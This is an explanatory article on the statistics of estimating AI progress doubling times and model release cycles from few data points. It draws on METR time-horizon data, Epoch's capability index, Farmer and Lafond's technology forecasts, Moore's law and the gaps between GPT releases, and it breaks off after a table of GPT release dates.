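# Estimating doubling times and training cycles from few observations

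## Doubling times, cycle lengths and the data behind them

Forecasts about AI often rest on one estimated period, either the time in which some measure of capability or computing power doubles or the time a developer takes to get from one major model to the next. Twenty observations would be a lot for such an estimate, and some estimates rest on four or five. Errors in these estimates grow when they are used to forecast several years ahead. If the estimated doubling time is a fifth too short, for example, every doubling adds to the forecast's error.

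The best-known case comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs for it, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In January 2026 METR published revised measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, and fitted the growth trend from three start dates. The estimated doubling time fell by more than half as the start date moved later, from 196 days for the full series since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

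| Window | Doubling time, older task suite | Doubling time, newer task suite | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the window. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the measured horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The full-series estimate did not change, but it mixes two suites because METR kept the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them.

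Even with more models, the estimated doubling time still depends on the period it covers. Dror Poleg, who charts a later METR results file with 26 models, lists about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. Earlier, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported the same pattern in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, putting the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Other analytical choices seem to matter much less. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times used to calculate every horizon, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

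### Growth rates, doubling times and cycles

If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm rises along a straight line. With a base-2 logarithm, each increase of 1 is one doubling, so the slope is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is the inverse of the slope. For example, at 0.01 doublings per day, one doubling takes 100 days.

Many sources report growth per year instead of a doubling time. The base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor is the number of doublings per year, and dividing 12 months by it gives the doubling time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that progress at the frontier corresponds to time horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year. The base-2 logarithm of 7.6 is 2.93, and 12 divided by 2.93 is 4.1 months. Raising 2 to the power of 12/4.1 converts this back to 7.6. The conversion is worth doing by hand,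 since Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text and, correctly, about 4 in the footnote with the arithmetic.

Differences in pace look larger when expressed as yearly growth factors than as doubling times. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier METR update, equates a doubling time of 7 months with growth of about 3.3-fold a year and one of 3.5 months with about 10-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. A reader who sees "3-fold" become "10-fold" may think progress became three times as fast, when the slope on a log scale only doubled.

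A cycle length is the time between two successive events of one kind, such as major training runs or model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, a cycle of 73 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this gap as "only 2.5 months". A cycle length is simpler to calculate than a doubling time because it doesn't require fitting a line or taking a logarithm. However, someone still has to decide which events count, and five events yield only four cycle lengths.

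Doubling times and cycle lengths are easy to confuse because both are measured in days or months. In the 73 days between those two Claude models, the measured time horizon rose from 320 minutes to 719, which is 1.17 doublings. The next cycle may not bring the same gain. If a developer releases models more often but each one improves less, the cycle length can fall while the doubling time stays the same.

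### What the series measure

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and read each model's horizon off a curve fitted to its successes and failures. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR explains on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours.

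Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so a trend that starts there includes most of this easier range, and some of its doublings probably took less improvement than the later ones.

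The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks because single benchmarks go stale within months or years, as models reach the top of them. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, developed the underlying method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In their framework, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50% when the difference is zero and climbs along an S-shaped curve as the difference grows. The first version combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ECI is a rescaled version that Epoch AI updates continuously.

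The index rises in a roughly straight line, and Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year since September 2024. A quantity that gains a constant number of points each year has no constant doubling time, so to get one an analyst must first convert the index into something that grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues did this with METR's data, where the logarithm of the time horizon rises about linearly with their capability score. The fit is decent, accounting for 85% of the variation among models, but any error in the conversion also affects the 7.6-fold figure.

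Anthropic keeps a version of the index, the AECI, for its own models. Outsiders know it mainly through METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on recursive self-improvement, that the AECI series includes three internal models stronger than any the public has seen.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures an input rather than an ability. It has grown exponentially, so a doubling time describes it well. Because developers seldom publish the number, outsiders usually have to estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training run, so the data points contain error even before anyone fits a trend to them.

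### Why there are so few observations

Most trend estimates leave out nearly all of the hundreds of models that developers have released. Analysts usually want to know how fast the best systems improve, so they keep only the frontier series, the models that each set a new record when released. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, 13 models define the trend since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer). The full table has well over a hundred others.

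Those 13 models also come from only three developers, with ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Several are closely related. GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and scored 0.29 points higher, and o3-pro scored 0.45 points higher than o3. Such a pair provides less information about the pace of the field than two unrelated models would, so the effective sample is probably smaller than 13.

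Which models count as frontier models depends on who is measuring and, to some extent, on luck, because small differences in score decide it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 on the ECI, 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro's record, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three points. On METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record by a wide margin.

METR's series is also short because, for Time Horizon 1.1, METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and only 11 of those 14 counted as state of the art. Of the 19 it did not remeasure, some were no longer available to the public, some needed major changes to the software through which a model uses tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable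 models. A copy of the tracker from September 2026 still had no values for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The suite is also running out of hard tasks. METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable since May 2026. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

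With so few data points, adding a handful can shift a result. The first hint that time horizons had sped up in 2024 rested on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The AECI estimate also shifted. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported that its progress was 1.7 times the earlier pace, while METR's figure in November 2026 was 1.9, a difference METR attributed to newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

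### A line through five models

Five of METR's measurements make a data set small enough to check by hand:

| Model | Developer | Release date | Days since the first | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 |
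| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | 346 | 719 | 9.49 |

These five values are an illustrative subset, and a line through them is not METR's own fit. They leave out at least one record-setter, GPT-5.2, which held the lead just before Claude Opus 4.6 with about half its horizon (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The last value, 719 minutes, was calculated after METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, and the other four were calculated before. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A corrected value for Claude Opus 4.5 would probably be somewhat lower, which would make the final jump look bigger.

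Each horizon is a rough estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a METR note on the limits of the measure, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still defended the long-run slope, because a trend can be visible across several orders of magnitude even when every single value is uncertain. The five models here range over one order of magnitude, so the uncertainty in each value affects their trend much more.

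The implied doubling time varies widely between neighbouring pairs of models, from 50 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The usual remedy is least squares, which picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Applied to the logarithms in the table, it gives a slope of 0.0092 doublings per day, or a doubling time of 109 days.

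An observation's residual is its distance from the line. On Claude Opus 4.5's release date, the line is at about 402 minutes, and the measured 320 minutes is 20% below it. The o3 model has the largest residual above the line, at 24%. Residuals on a logarithmic scale are proportions, so a 20% miss counts the same at one hour as at twelve.

A different handful of models would have produced a different slope. The standard error estimates how much the fitted slope typically differs from the true one because of this variation. It grows with the scatter around the line and shrinks with more points or a longer time span. For the five models, it is about 0.0011 doublings per day, or 12% of the slope. This calculation assumes independent noise, meaning that one model's deviation from the trend is unrelated to the next model's.

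A confidence interval expresses such uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This corresponds to a time-horizon doubling time of 4.1 months, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.0. Faster growth means a shorter doubling time, so the upper end of the growth interval gives the lower end of the doubling-time interval. The doubling-time interval is also not symmetric around the estimate.

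METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days calculated by resampling tasks and test runs. The interval shows how much the estimate might have varied with different tasks, but not with different models. METR's table gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time since 2024, which is based on the shortest window.

A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, so it has to cover both the uncertainty about the trend line and the scatter of individual models around it. Epoch AI calculates one for the next model to set a record on the ECI by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each fitted line. The 90% range is about 6 points wide for August 2025, in the middle of the data, and about 10 points wide for January 2027, from 166 to 176. At 14 points a year, 10 points is almost nine months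 of progress.

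## How many observations a doubling time needs

The slope fitted to the five models has a standard error of 12%. The formula for this error also gives the number of observations a trend needs before its doubling time is worth quoting. That number depends on how noise behaves from one observation to the next, which a short series seldom has enough data to show.

### The error of a fitted slope

Suppose that each observation y is a true trend plus some noise, y = a + βx + e. Here x is the date, β is the true slope, and the noise e has a standard deviation of σ. Least squares estimates the slope as

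b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²

The bars mark averages, and Sxx measures how widely the observations spread out in time. Putting the equation for y into the formula for b gives

b = β + Σ(x − x̄)e / Sxx

The estimated slope is the true slope plus a weighted sum of the noise, divided by Sxx. Observations far from the middle of the period have the largest weights. If the noise is independent, the weighted sum has variance σ²Sxx, so the estimated slope has variance σ²/Sxx and standard error σ/√Sxx.

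Sxx is easy to calculate when the observations are evenly spaced. Five observations lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 spacings from the middle, and the squared distances add up to 10. For n observations the sum is n(n² − 1)/12, which grows roughly as the cube of n, so the standard error shrinks roughly as n to the power 1.5. Twice as many observations at the same spacing cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for a simple average.

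Most of this gain comes from the longer history. Going from five observations to nine at the same spacing cuts the standard error by 59%, while fitting nine observations into the original period cuts it by only 18%. Testing more models from the same year therefore reduces the error only a little. A later start date increases it considerably, since halving both the window and the number of models nearly triples the standard error. METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024 is thus probably the least precise of its three estimates.

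The next table assumes one observation per doubling time and noise of half a doubling, which puts a typical observation 41% above the trend or 29% below it. The half-width is the distance from the estimated slope to either end of its 95% confidence interval, as a percentage of the slope. The last column converts the interval into days for a doubling time of 100 days.

| Observations | Standard error of the slope | Student-t multiplier | 95% half-width | Interval for the doubling time |
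|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 12.71 | 449% | no upper end |
| 4 | 22% | 4.30 | 96% | 51 to about 2,600 days |
| 5 | 16% | 3.18 | 50% | 67 to 201 days |
| 6 | 12% | 2.78 | 33% | 75 to 150 days |
| 8 | 7.7% | 2.45 | 19% | 84 to 123 days |
| 10 | 5.5% | 2.31 | 13% | 89 to 115 days |
| 20 | 1.9% | 2.10 | 4% | 96 to 104 days |

These intervals are for a typical data set, one whose estimated slope and noise equal the true values. Intervals from real data sets vary around these, and they vary widely with only three or four observations.

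The multiplier in the third column accounts for much of the width of the intervals in the smallest samples. If the noise level were known, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either way. In practice the analyst has to estimate the noise from the residuals of the same few points, and in a small sample that estimate can be much too low. Student's t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom. Here that is the number of observations minus two, because estimating the line's level and slope uses up one each. Three observations leave one degree of freedom and a multiplier of almost 13.

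Going from three observations to five cuts the half-width about ninefold, because the standard error shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and the multiplier by a factor of 4. If the noise level were known from elsewhere, the half-width with five observations would be 31% instead of 50%. Outside information about the noise helps most when the sample is very small.

### From the slope to the doubling time

When the sample is small, converting an interval for the slope into one for the doubling time can make it very lopsided. With five observations, the slope interval could run from about half the estimate to one and a half times it. Halving the slope doubles the doubling time, but raising the slope by half shortens the doubling time by only a third. The symmetric slope interval therefore becomes a doubling-time interval that extends 33 days below the estimate and 101 days above it.

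Descriptions of progress can also go wrong because the doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the newer task suite, where the doubling time is 131 days instead of 165. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the slope, which is the pace of progress, is 26% higher.

One shortcut is to calculate a standard error for the doubling time directly and extend the interval equally in both directions. For the five example models, this gives 68 to 150 days, whereas inverting the slope interval gives 79 to 174. The shortcut understates how long the doubling time could be, and it gives a finite upper limit even when the slope interval includes zero, meaning the data can't rule out no growth.

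That worst case arises when the slope interval reaches zero. A slope of zero means the quantity never doubles, so as the lower end of the slope interval approaches zero, the upper end of the doubling-time interval goes to infinity. With four observations in the table, the lower end is only 4% of the estimated slope, and the doubling time could be as long as 2,600 days. With three, the slope interval extends below zero, so the data are compatible with any doubling time above 18 days, with no growth, and with a quantity that takes 29 days or longer to halve.

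Statisticians call this Fieller's problem, after Edgar Fieller, who worked out confidence intervals for ratios. A doubling time is a ratio with the slope in the denominator, and if the data can't rule out a slope of zero, no method can give a finite interval with the stated coverage. An unbounded interval is then a correct result, and it means that the observations have not yet established that the quantity is growing.

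### When shocks last

Everything so far assumes independent noise around a fixed line, but technology may not work like that. If a developer finds a better way to train models, its later models will keep the improvement and competitors will probably copy it, so the whole series moves up and stays up.

A random walk with drift describes this second kind of noise:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Each value is the previous value plus the average growth μ, called the drift, and a new shock. The series has no tendency to return to a fixed line, so the shocks accumulate.

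The natural estimate of the drift is the average change per step. When the changes are added together, every value between the first and the last cancels out, which leaves

μ̂ = (last value − first value) / m

where m is the number of steps, one fewer than the number of observations. The values in between still help to estimate the size of the shocks, but they have no effect on the slope. If each shock has a standard deviation of K, the standard error of the drift is K/√m. It falls with the square root of the number of steps, far more slowly than under independent noise.

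| Observations | Half-width, independent noise | Half-width, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 449% | 449% |
| 4 | 96% | 124% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 33% | 62% |
| 8 | 19% | 46% |
| 10 | 13% | 38% |
| 20 | 4% | 24% |

Both columns set the noise level at half a doubling, but the noise is a temporary deviation in the first column and a lasting shock at each step in the second. The two columns agree at three observations because a least-squares line through three evenly spaced points takes its slope from only the first and last, as the random-walk estimate does. They diverge quickly after that, and a half-width of 20% requires eight observations under independent noise but 28 under a random walk. At one observation per doubling time, 28 observations would cover 27 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 134 million.

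Under a random walk, the precision of the estimated drift depends on how long the history is. Extra observations within that period improve only the estimate of the noise. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the measured time horizon doubled about 7.7 times. If shocks amount to half a doubling per doubling time, the half-width over that period cannot fall below about 35%, however many models METR tests in between.

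If an analyst fits a least-squares line to data that actually come from a random walk, the slope is nearly as good an estimate as the one from the two end points. However, the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small, by a factor of about 2.4 for five evenly spaced observations and 3.6 for ten. The understatement grows with more data because the formula treats each new point as independent evidence about a fixed line, although most of the point's value carries over from earlier points.

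### A test on 53 technologies

Many short series together might show which kind of noise is more realistic, even though one alone can't. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to industrial chemicals, beer and milk. They kept the 53 with a statistically significant rate of improvement. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly values, so each one alone has the same limitation as an AI trend.

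They treated the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. The drift and the size of the shocks could differ between technologies, but the process had the same form for all 53, so they could pool the forecast errors.

Farmer and Lafond ran a hindcast, which uses data up to a past date to predict later years whose outcomes are already known. For every possible starting year, they took the six most recent values, which contain five yearly changes, and estimated the drift from the first and last. They then extended this drift from the latest cost and compared the result with what happened. Limiting the forecasts to 20 years ahead left 6,391 of them. They chose this very short window mainly because it allowed so many tests.

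The random-walk model also predicts how large the errors should be. A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive each year, and their combined variance after τ years is τK². The estimated drift is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large, so its variance is τ²K²/m. Together they give

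forecast variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five yearly changes, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The two sources of error contribute equally at five years, but the error in the drift accounts for 80 of the 100 at twenty. The error in the drift therefore matters more than future shocks when the forecast reaches further ahead than the window is long. Because the analyst must also estimate K from those few changes, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes.

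The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula says they should, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to shocks that tend to persist from year to year. In their extended model, each year's change includes that year's shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's. When θ is positive, good years tend to follow good years, and shocks cancel less often than the simple model assumes.

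No single series was long enough to estimate θ, so Farmer and Lafond looked for one value for all 53. Averaging the rough estimates from the individual technologies gave about 0.25, while choosing the value that best reproduced the observed errors gave 0.63. They checked both values against thousands of simulated copies of the whole data set, because forecasts from overlapping windows share data and are not independent. They rejected 0.25 and accepted 0.63.

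As the theory also predicted, forecast errors from all technologies and horizons fell close to a single Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom after rescaling for volatility and forecast distance. For the six-year window, this means four degrees of freedom and a 95% range of ±2.78 standard errors, compared with ±1.96 for a normal distribution. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead showed some sign of bias, with actual progress slower than predicted, but few technologies had histories long enough to test this.

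Forecast errors kept falling as the window grew to 16 yearly changes, the longest Farmer and Lafond reported in detail. They fell at about the rate one would expect if each technology's underlying pace had stayed constant. Some of the 53 technologies had clear breaks in trend, and the errors include the effect of those breaks. An analyst who drops the early part of a series because the pace may have changed is therefore discarding data that, on average, improved forecasts.

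Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. The computing series are the most useful comparison for AI. Calculated from Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the typical shock over one halving of cost is about 0.4 of a halving for transistors, 0.5 for hard disks and 0.7 for DRAM memory chips. The half-doubling in the table above is a reasonable round number for fast-moving hardware, but AI capabilities may not behave the same way.

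Selection also probably makes these results somewhat more favorable to trend forecasting than a random sample would have been. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole history, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They also collected data based on what was available. The results therefore describe technologies that did improve.

### The size of the correction

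Later work by Lafond and others changed the correction for persistent shocks more than it changed the basic model. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 of the same technologies and related cost to cumulative production instead of time. For forecasts well into the future from a reasonably long history, they simplified the variance to

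K² × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

The middle term is the whole correction. At the earlier value of 0.63, it equals 1.90 and makes an interval about 38% wider than under an ordinary random walk. Lafond and colleagues used averages across technologies, 0.23 for the time-based model and 0.19 for the production-based model. At 0.23, the correction is 1.44 and the interval is 20% wider.

This smaller value is uncertain. Lafond and colleagues also tried to infer the persistence from the forecast errors and got about 0.4, but the result changed with the lengths of the window and the forecast. They took this as a sign that the model was missing something, and they adopted the simple average partly for convenience. It is safer to assume that persistent shocks widen an interval by between a fifth and two fifths.

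Some of this persistence may arise because the cost data are yearly averages. Averaging a random walk over each year creates a correlation between neighbouring changes even if the original shocks were unrelated. AI trends use individual models on their release dates, so this cause is absent, but others could easily be present, such as a research advance that takes several releases to spread.

Lafond and colleagues also found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than those based on time. Cumulative production had mostly grown at a steady exponential rate, so it gave almost the same information as the date. The two kinds of forecast would differ much only if that growth rate changed.

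Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the growth of AI time horizons to the growth of training compute, noting that both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. As long as that continues, a trend in time and a trend in compute will fit the data about equally well. If compute growth slows, a line fitted to dates will still project the old pace, and nothing in the past observations will have indicated a slowdown.

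### Both models applied to the example

The five AI models are unevenly spaced in time, so Sxx for their least-squares line has to be calculated from the actual dates, which gives 84,631 squared days. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.314 doublings. Dividing this by the square root of Sxx gives a standard error of 0.00108 doublings per day for the slope. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval around the slope of 0.00917 runs from 0.0057 to 0.0126 doublings per day. The estimated doubling time is therefore 109 days, with an interval of 79 to 174 days.

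The random walk estimates its slope from only the first and last models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon rose by 3.58 doublings in the 346 days between them, which gives a doubling time of 97 days. This is shorter than the least-squares estimate because the first model lies below the least-squares line and the last lies above it. Because the random-walk estimate depends on only two models, it is also more sensitive to error in the last measurement.

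Calculating the interval takes more care when the observations are unevenly spaced. In a random walk that runs continuously, more shocks accumulate over a longer gap, so the variance of each change should be proportional to the number of days it covers. On that basis, the shocks amount to about 0.56 doublings over an average gap. The drift has a standard error of 0.0032 doublings per day, three times that of the least-squares slope. Its interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.0206, which corresponds to doubling times from 49 days to about 23 years. The upper figure has no practical meaning, because a tiny change in the data would push the lower end of the drift interval below zero and leave the doubling time with no upper limit.

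The result is quite different if each release, rather than each day, brings a shock of the same typical size. The four gains were fairly similar, at 1.01, 0.82, 0.58 and 1.17 doublings. They look erratic only when divided by time, because the two largest gains came in the two shortest gaps. If we treat the releases as equal steps and take the average gap of 86.5 days as given, the interval for the doubling time is 67 to 176 days.

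| Assumption about the noise | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deviations from a line | 109 days | 79 to 174 days |
| Random walk, shocks grow with elapsed time | 97 days | 49 days to practically unbounded |
| Random walk, one shock of equal size per release | 97 days | 67 to 176 days |

Allowing for persistent shocks would widen the random-walk intervals further. With θ at 0.63 and only four changes, they would widen by about 30%, which would leave the middle row with no upper limit.

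The estimates differ by only 12 days, but their intervals differ so much that the choice of noise model determines whether these five observations contain useful information about the pace of progress. A doubling time of a year falls outside the interval from least squares but inside the one from the continuous random walk.

### Which model suits AI

Part of the noise in an AI series comes from measurement, and much of that should be independent. METR fits each model's success curve separately, so one model's unlucky failures don't affect another's estimated horizon. The choice of tasks adds more measurement noise. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, when the task suite changed, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a shift of 0.15 doublings, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, a shift of 0.63 doublings. The residuals around the fitted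 line have a standard deviation of only 0.31 doublings, so measurement choices could plausibly explain most of them.

For the abilities being measured, however, the random walk seems much closer to the truth. Developers build on their earlier models and on published research, and a method that works tends to stay in use. Later releases kept the gains from reasoning models, for example. Farmer and Lafond's results also support the random walk, which gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed line, especially over short horizons.

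An AI series therefore probably combines lasting shocks in capability with temporary errors in measurement. The extended model can represent this mixture through θ. If one model's measured horizon is too high, the change leading up to it is too large and the next change is too small. Measurement error thus makes neighbouring changes negatively correlated, which corresponds to a negative θ. At θ = −1 the shocks cancel completely and the model becomes independent noise around a fixed line, while at θ = 0 it is an ordinary random walk. These are the two baseline models, and AI series may well lie between them. When θ is positive, the shocks reinforce one another.

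A frontier series includes only models that beat the previous best, so every change in it is positive. An ordinary random walk and independent noise both allow setbacks. Under either assumption, leaving out the disappointing models makes progress look smoother than it was and the estimated noise smaller than it should be.

A common check, the Durbin–Watson statistic, does not distinguish independent noise from a random walk in these five observations. The statistic compares the changes between neighbouring residuals with the size of the residuals. Lasting shocks make neighbouring residuals similar, which lowers it. For a line fitted to five evenly spaced observations, its average is about 2.5 under independent noise and about 2.3 under a random walk. Under independent noise, it typically varies by 0.6 from one sample to the next. Its value for the five AI models is 2.6, which is unremarkable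 in both cases.

The reason is that a line fitted to five points is flexible enough to follow much of the random walk's wandering, which leaves residuals that look almost independent. Longer series make it easier to tell a random walk from independent errors around a trend, but even Farmer and Lafond considered most of their cost histories much too short for the standard tests of whether shocks last. Lafond and colleagues ran several such tests anyway. The results generally favoured the random walk, but Lafond and colleagues gave them limited weight because the series were so short.

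More observations from METR have not removed this kind of ambiguity. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares a straight line, a quadratic curve and a power law fitted to the same measurements. The average date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month of work ranges from November 2027 to September 2028, depending on the curve. The intervals around these dates overlap heavily, and the data are not enough to choose among the three curves.

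With so little evidence in the series itself, the sensible default is to calculate both the random-walk and least-squares baselines and state which one a forecast depends on. If only one interval can be reported, the random walk is the more cautious choice for judging how precisely past data determine the underlying pace. Least squares is easier to defend for describing the average pace over the observed period, where the task is mostly to smooth out measurement error.

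### Moore's revised estimate

The best-known doubling time in technology also began with a handful of observations. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on the most economical computer chips for 1959 and 1962 to 1965. The number had doubled about every year. He extended the line ten years, to about 65,000 components on a chip in 1975.

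The yearly doubling held up fairly well over that decade. In 1975, however, Moore expected the pace to slow to one doubling every two years by about 1980. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

His five dates allow a rough test of the two noise models. Independent noise of half a doubling per observation would give a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.35 doublings a year, which excludes the later rate of 0.5. A random walk with shocks of half a doubling per year would give 0.35 to 1.65, which includes that rate. The narrower interval would have been fine for the next ten years, but the wider one would have been the better guide over the next twenty.

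One case proves little, especially with an assumed noise level. Accumulated shocks may also be the wrong description of what happened after 1975, since Moore expected the slope itself to change. He believed that clever circuit design had contributed much of the earlier growth and that designers had little room left for more such gains. He based this on his knowledge of how engineers made the chips, which an interval calculated from the five points of 1965 could not reflect.

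## Estimating a training or release cycle from a few gaps

The natural estimate of a cycle length is the average gap between events, which is the time from the first event to the last divided by the number of gaps. If each release starts the wait for the next one, a delay pushes back every later date, so the dates follow a random walk whose drift is the cycle length. The precision of the average then depends on how many gaps there are and how much they vary.

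### Irregular and regular gaps

Gaps between events follow an exponential distribution when an event is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one happened. Most gaps are then short, a few are very long, and their standard deviation equals their mean.

If the gaps are exponentially distributed, the confidence interval for their mean has an exact formula. Twice the total length of n gaps, divided by the true mean, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With five gaps, this ratio lies between 3.25 and 20.48 in 95% of samples. The total is five times the observed mean, so the 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from 10/20.48 to 10/3.25 times the observed mean, or 0.49 to 3.08 times.

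Few developers are likely to be that erratic, because training and testing a model take time, which should make very short gaps rare. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, can describe more regular gaps. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of gaps lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. The last column of the table assumes the observed gaps have exactly this spread.

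| Number of gaps | Exponential gaps: true mean as a multiple of the observed mean | Lognormal gaps: typical gap known to within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 to 4.85 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.49 to 3.08 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.59 to 2.09 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.72 to 1.48 | 1.2 |

If three exponentially distributed gaps average one year, the true mean could be anywhere from five months to almost five years. The precision of the estimate depends as much on how regular the gaps are as on how many there are. Five gaps of the more regular kind give about as precise an estimate as ten exponential ones, and ten give about as precise an estimate as thirty.

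The analyst has to estimate the regularity from the same few gaps. If five gaps have a log standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.30 to 1.44. Exponential gaps have a log standard deviation of about 1.28, so five gaps that look fairly regular could come from a process almost that erratic. The lognormal column already allows for this uncertainty through Student's t multiplier. If the log standard deviation were known from other evidence to be 0.5, the factor for three gaps would be 1.8 instead of 3.5.

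### From GPT-1 to GPT-6

OpenAI's numbered GPT models are the longest-running series of their kind, and they still provide only five gaps.

| Model | Date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 |

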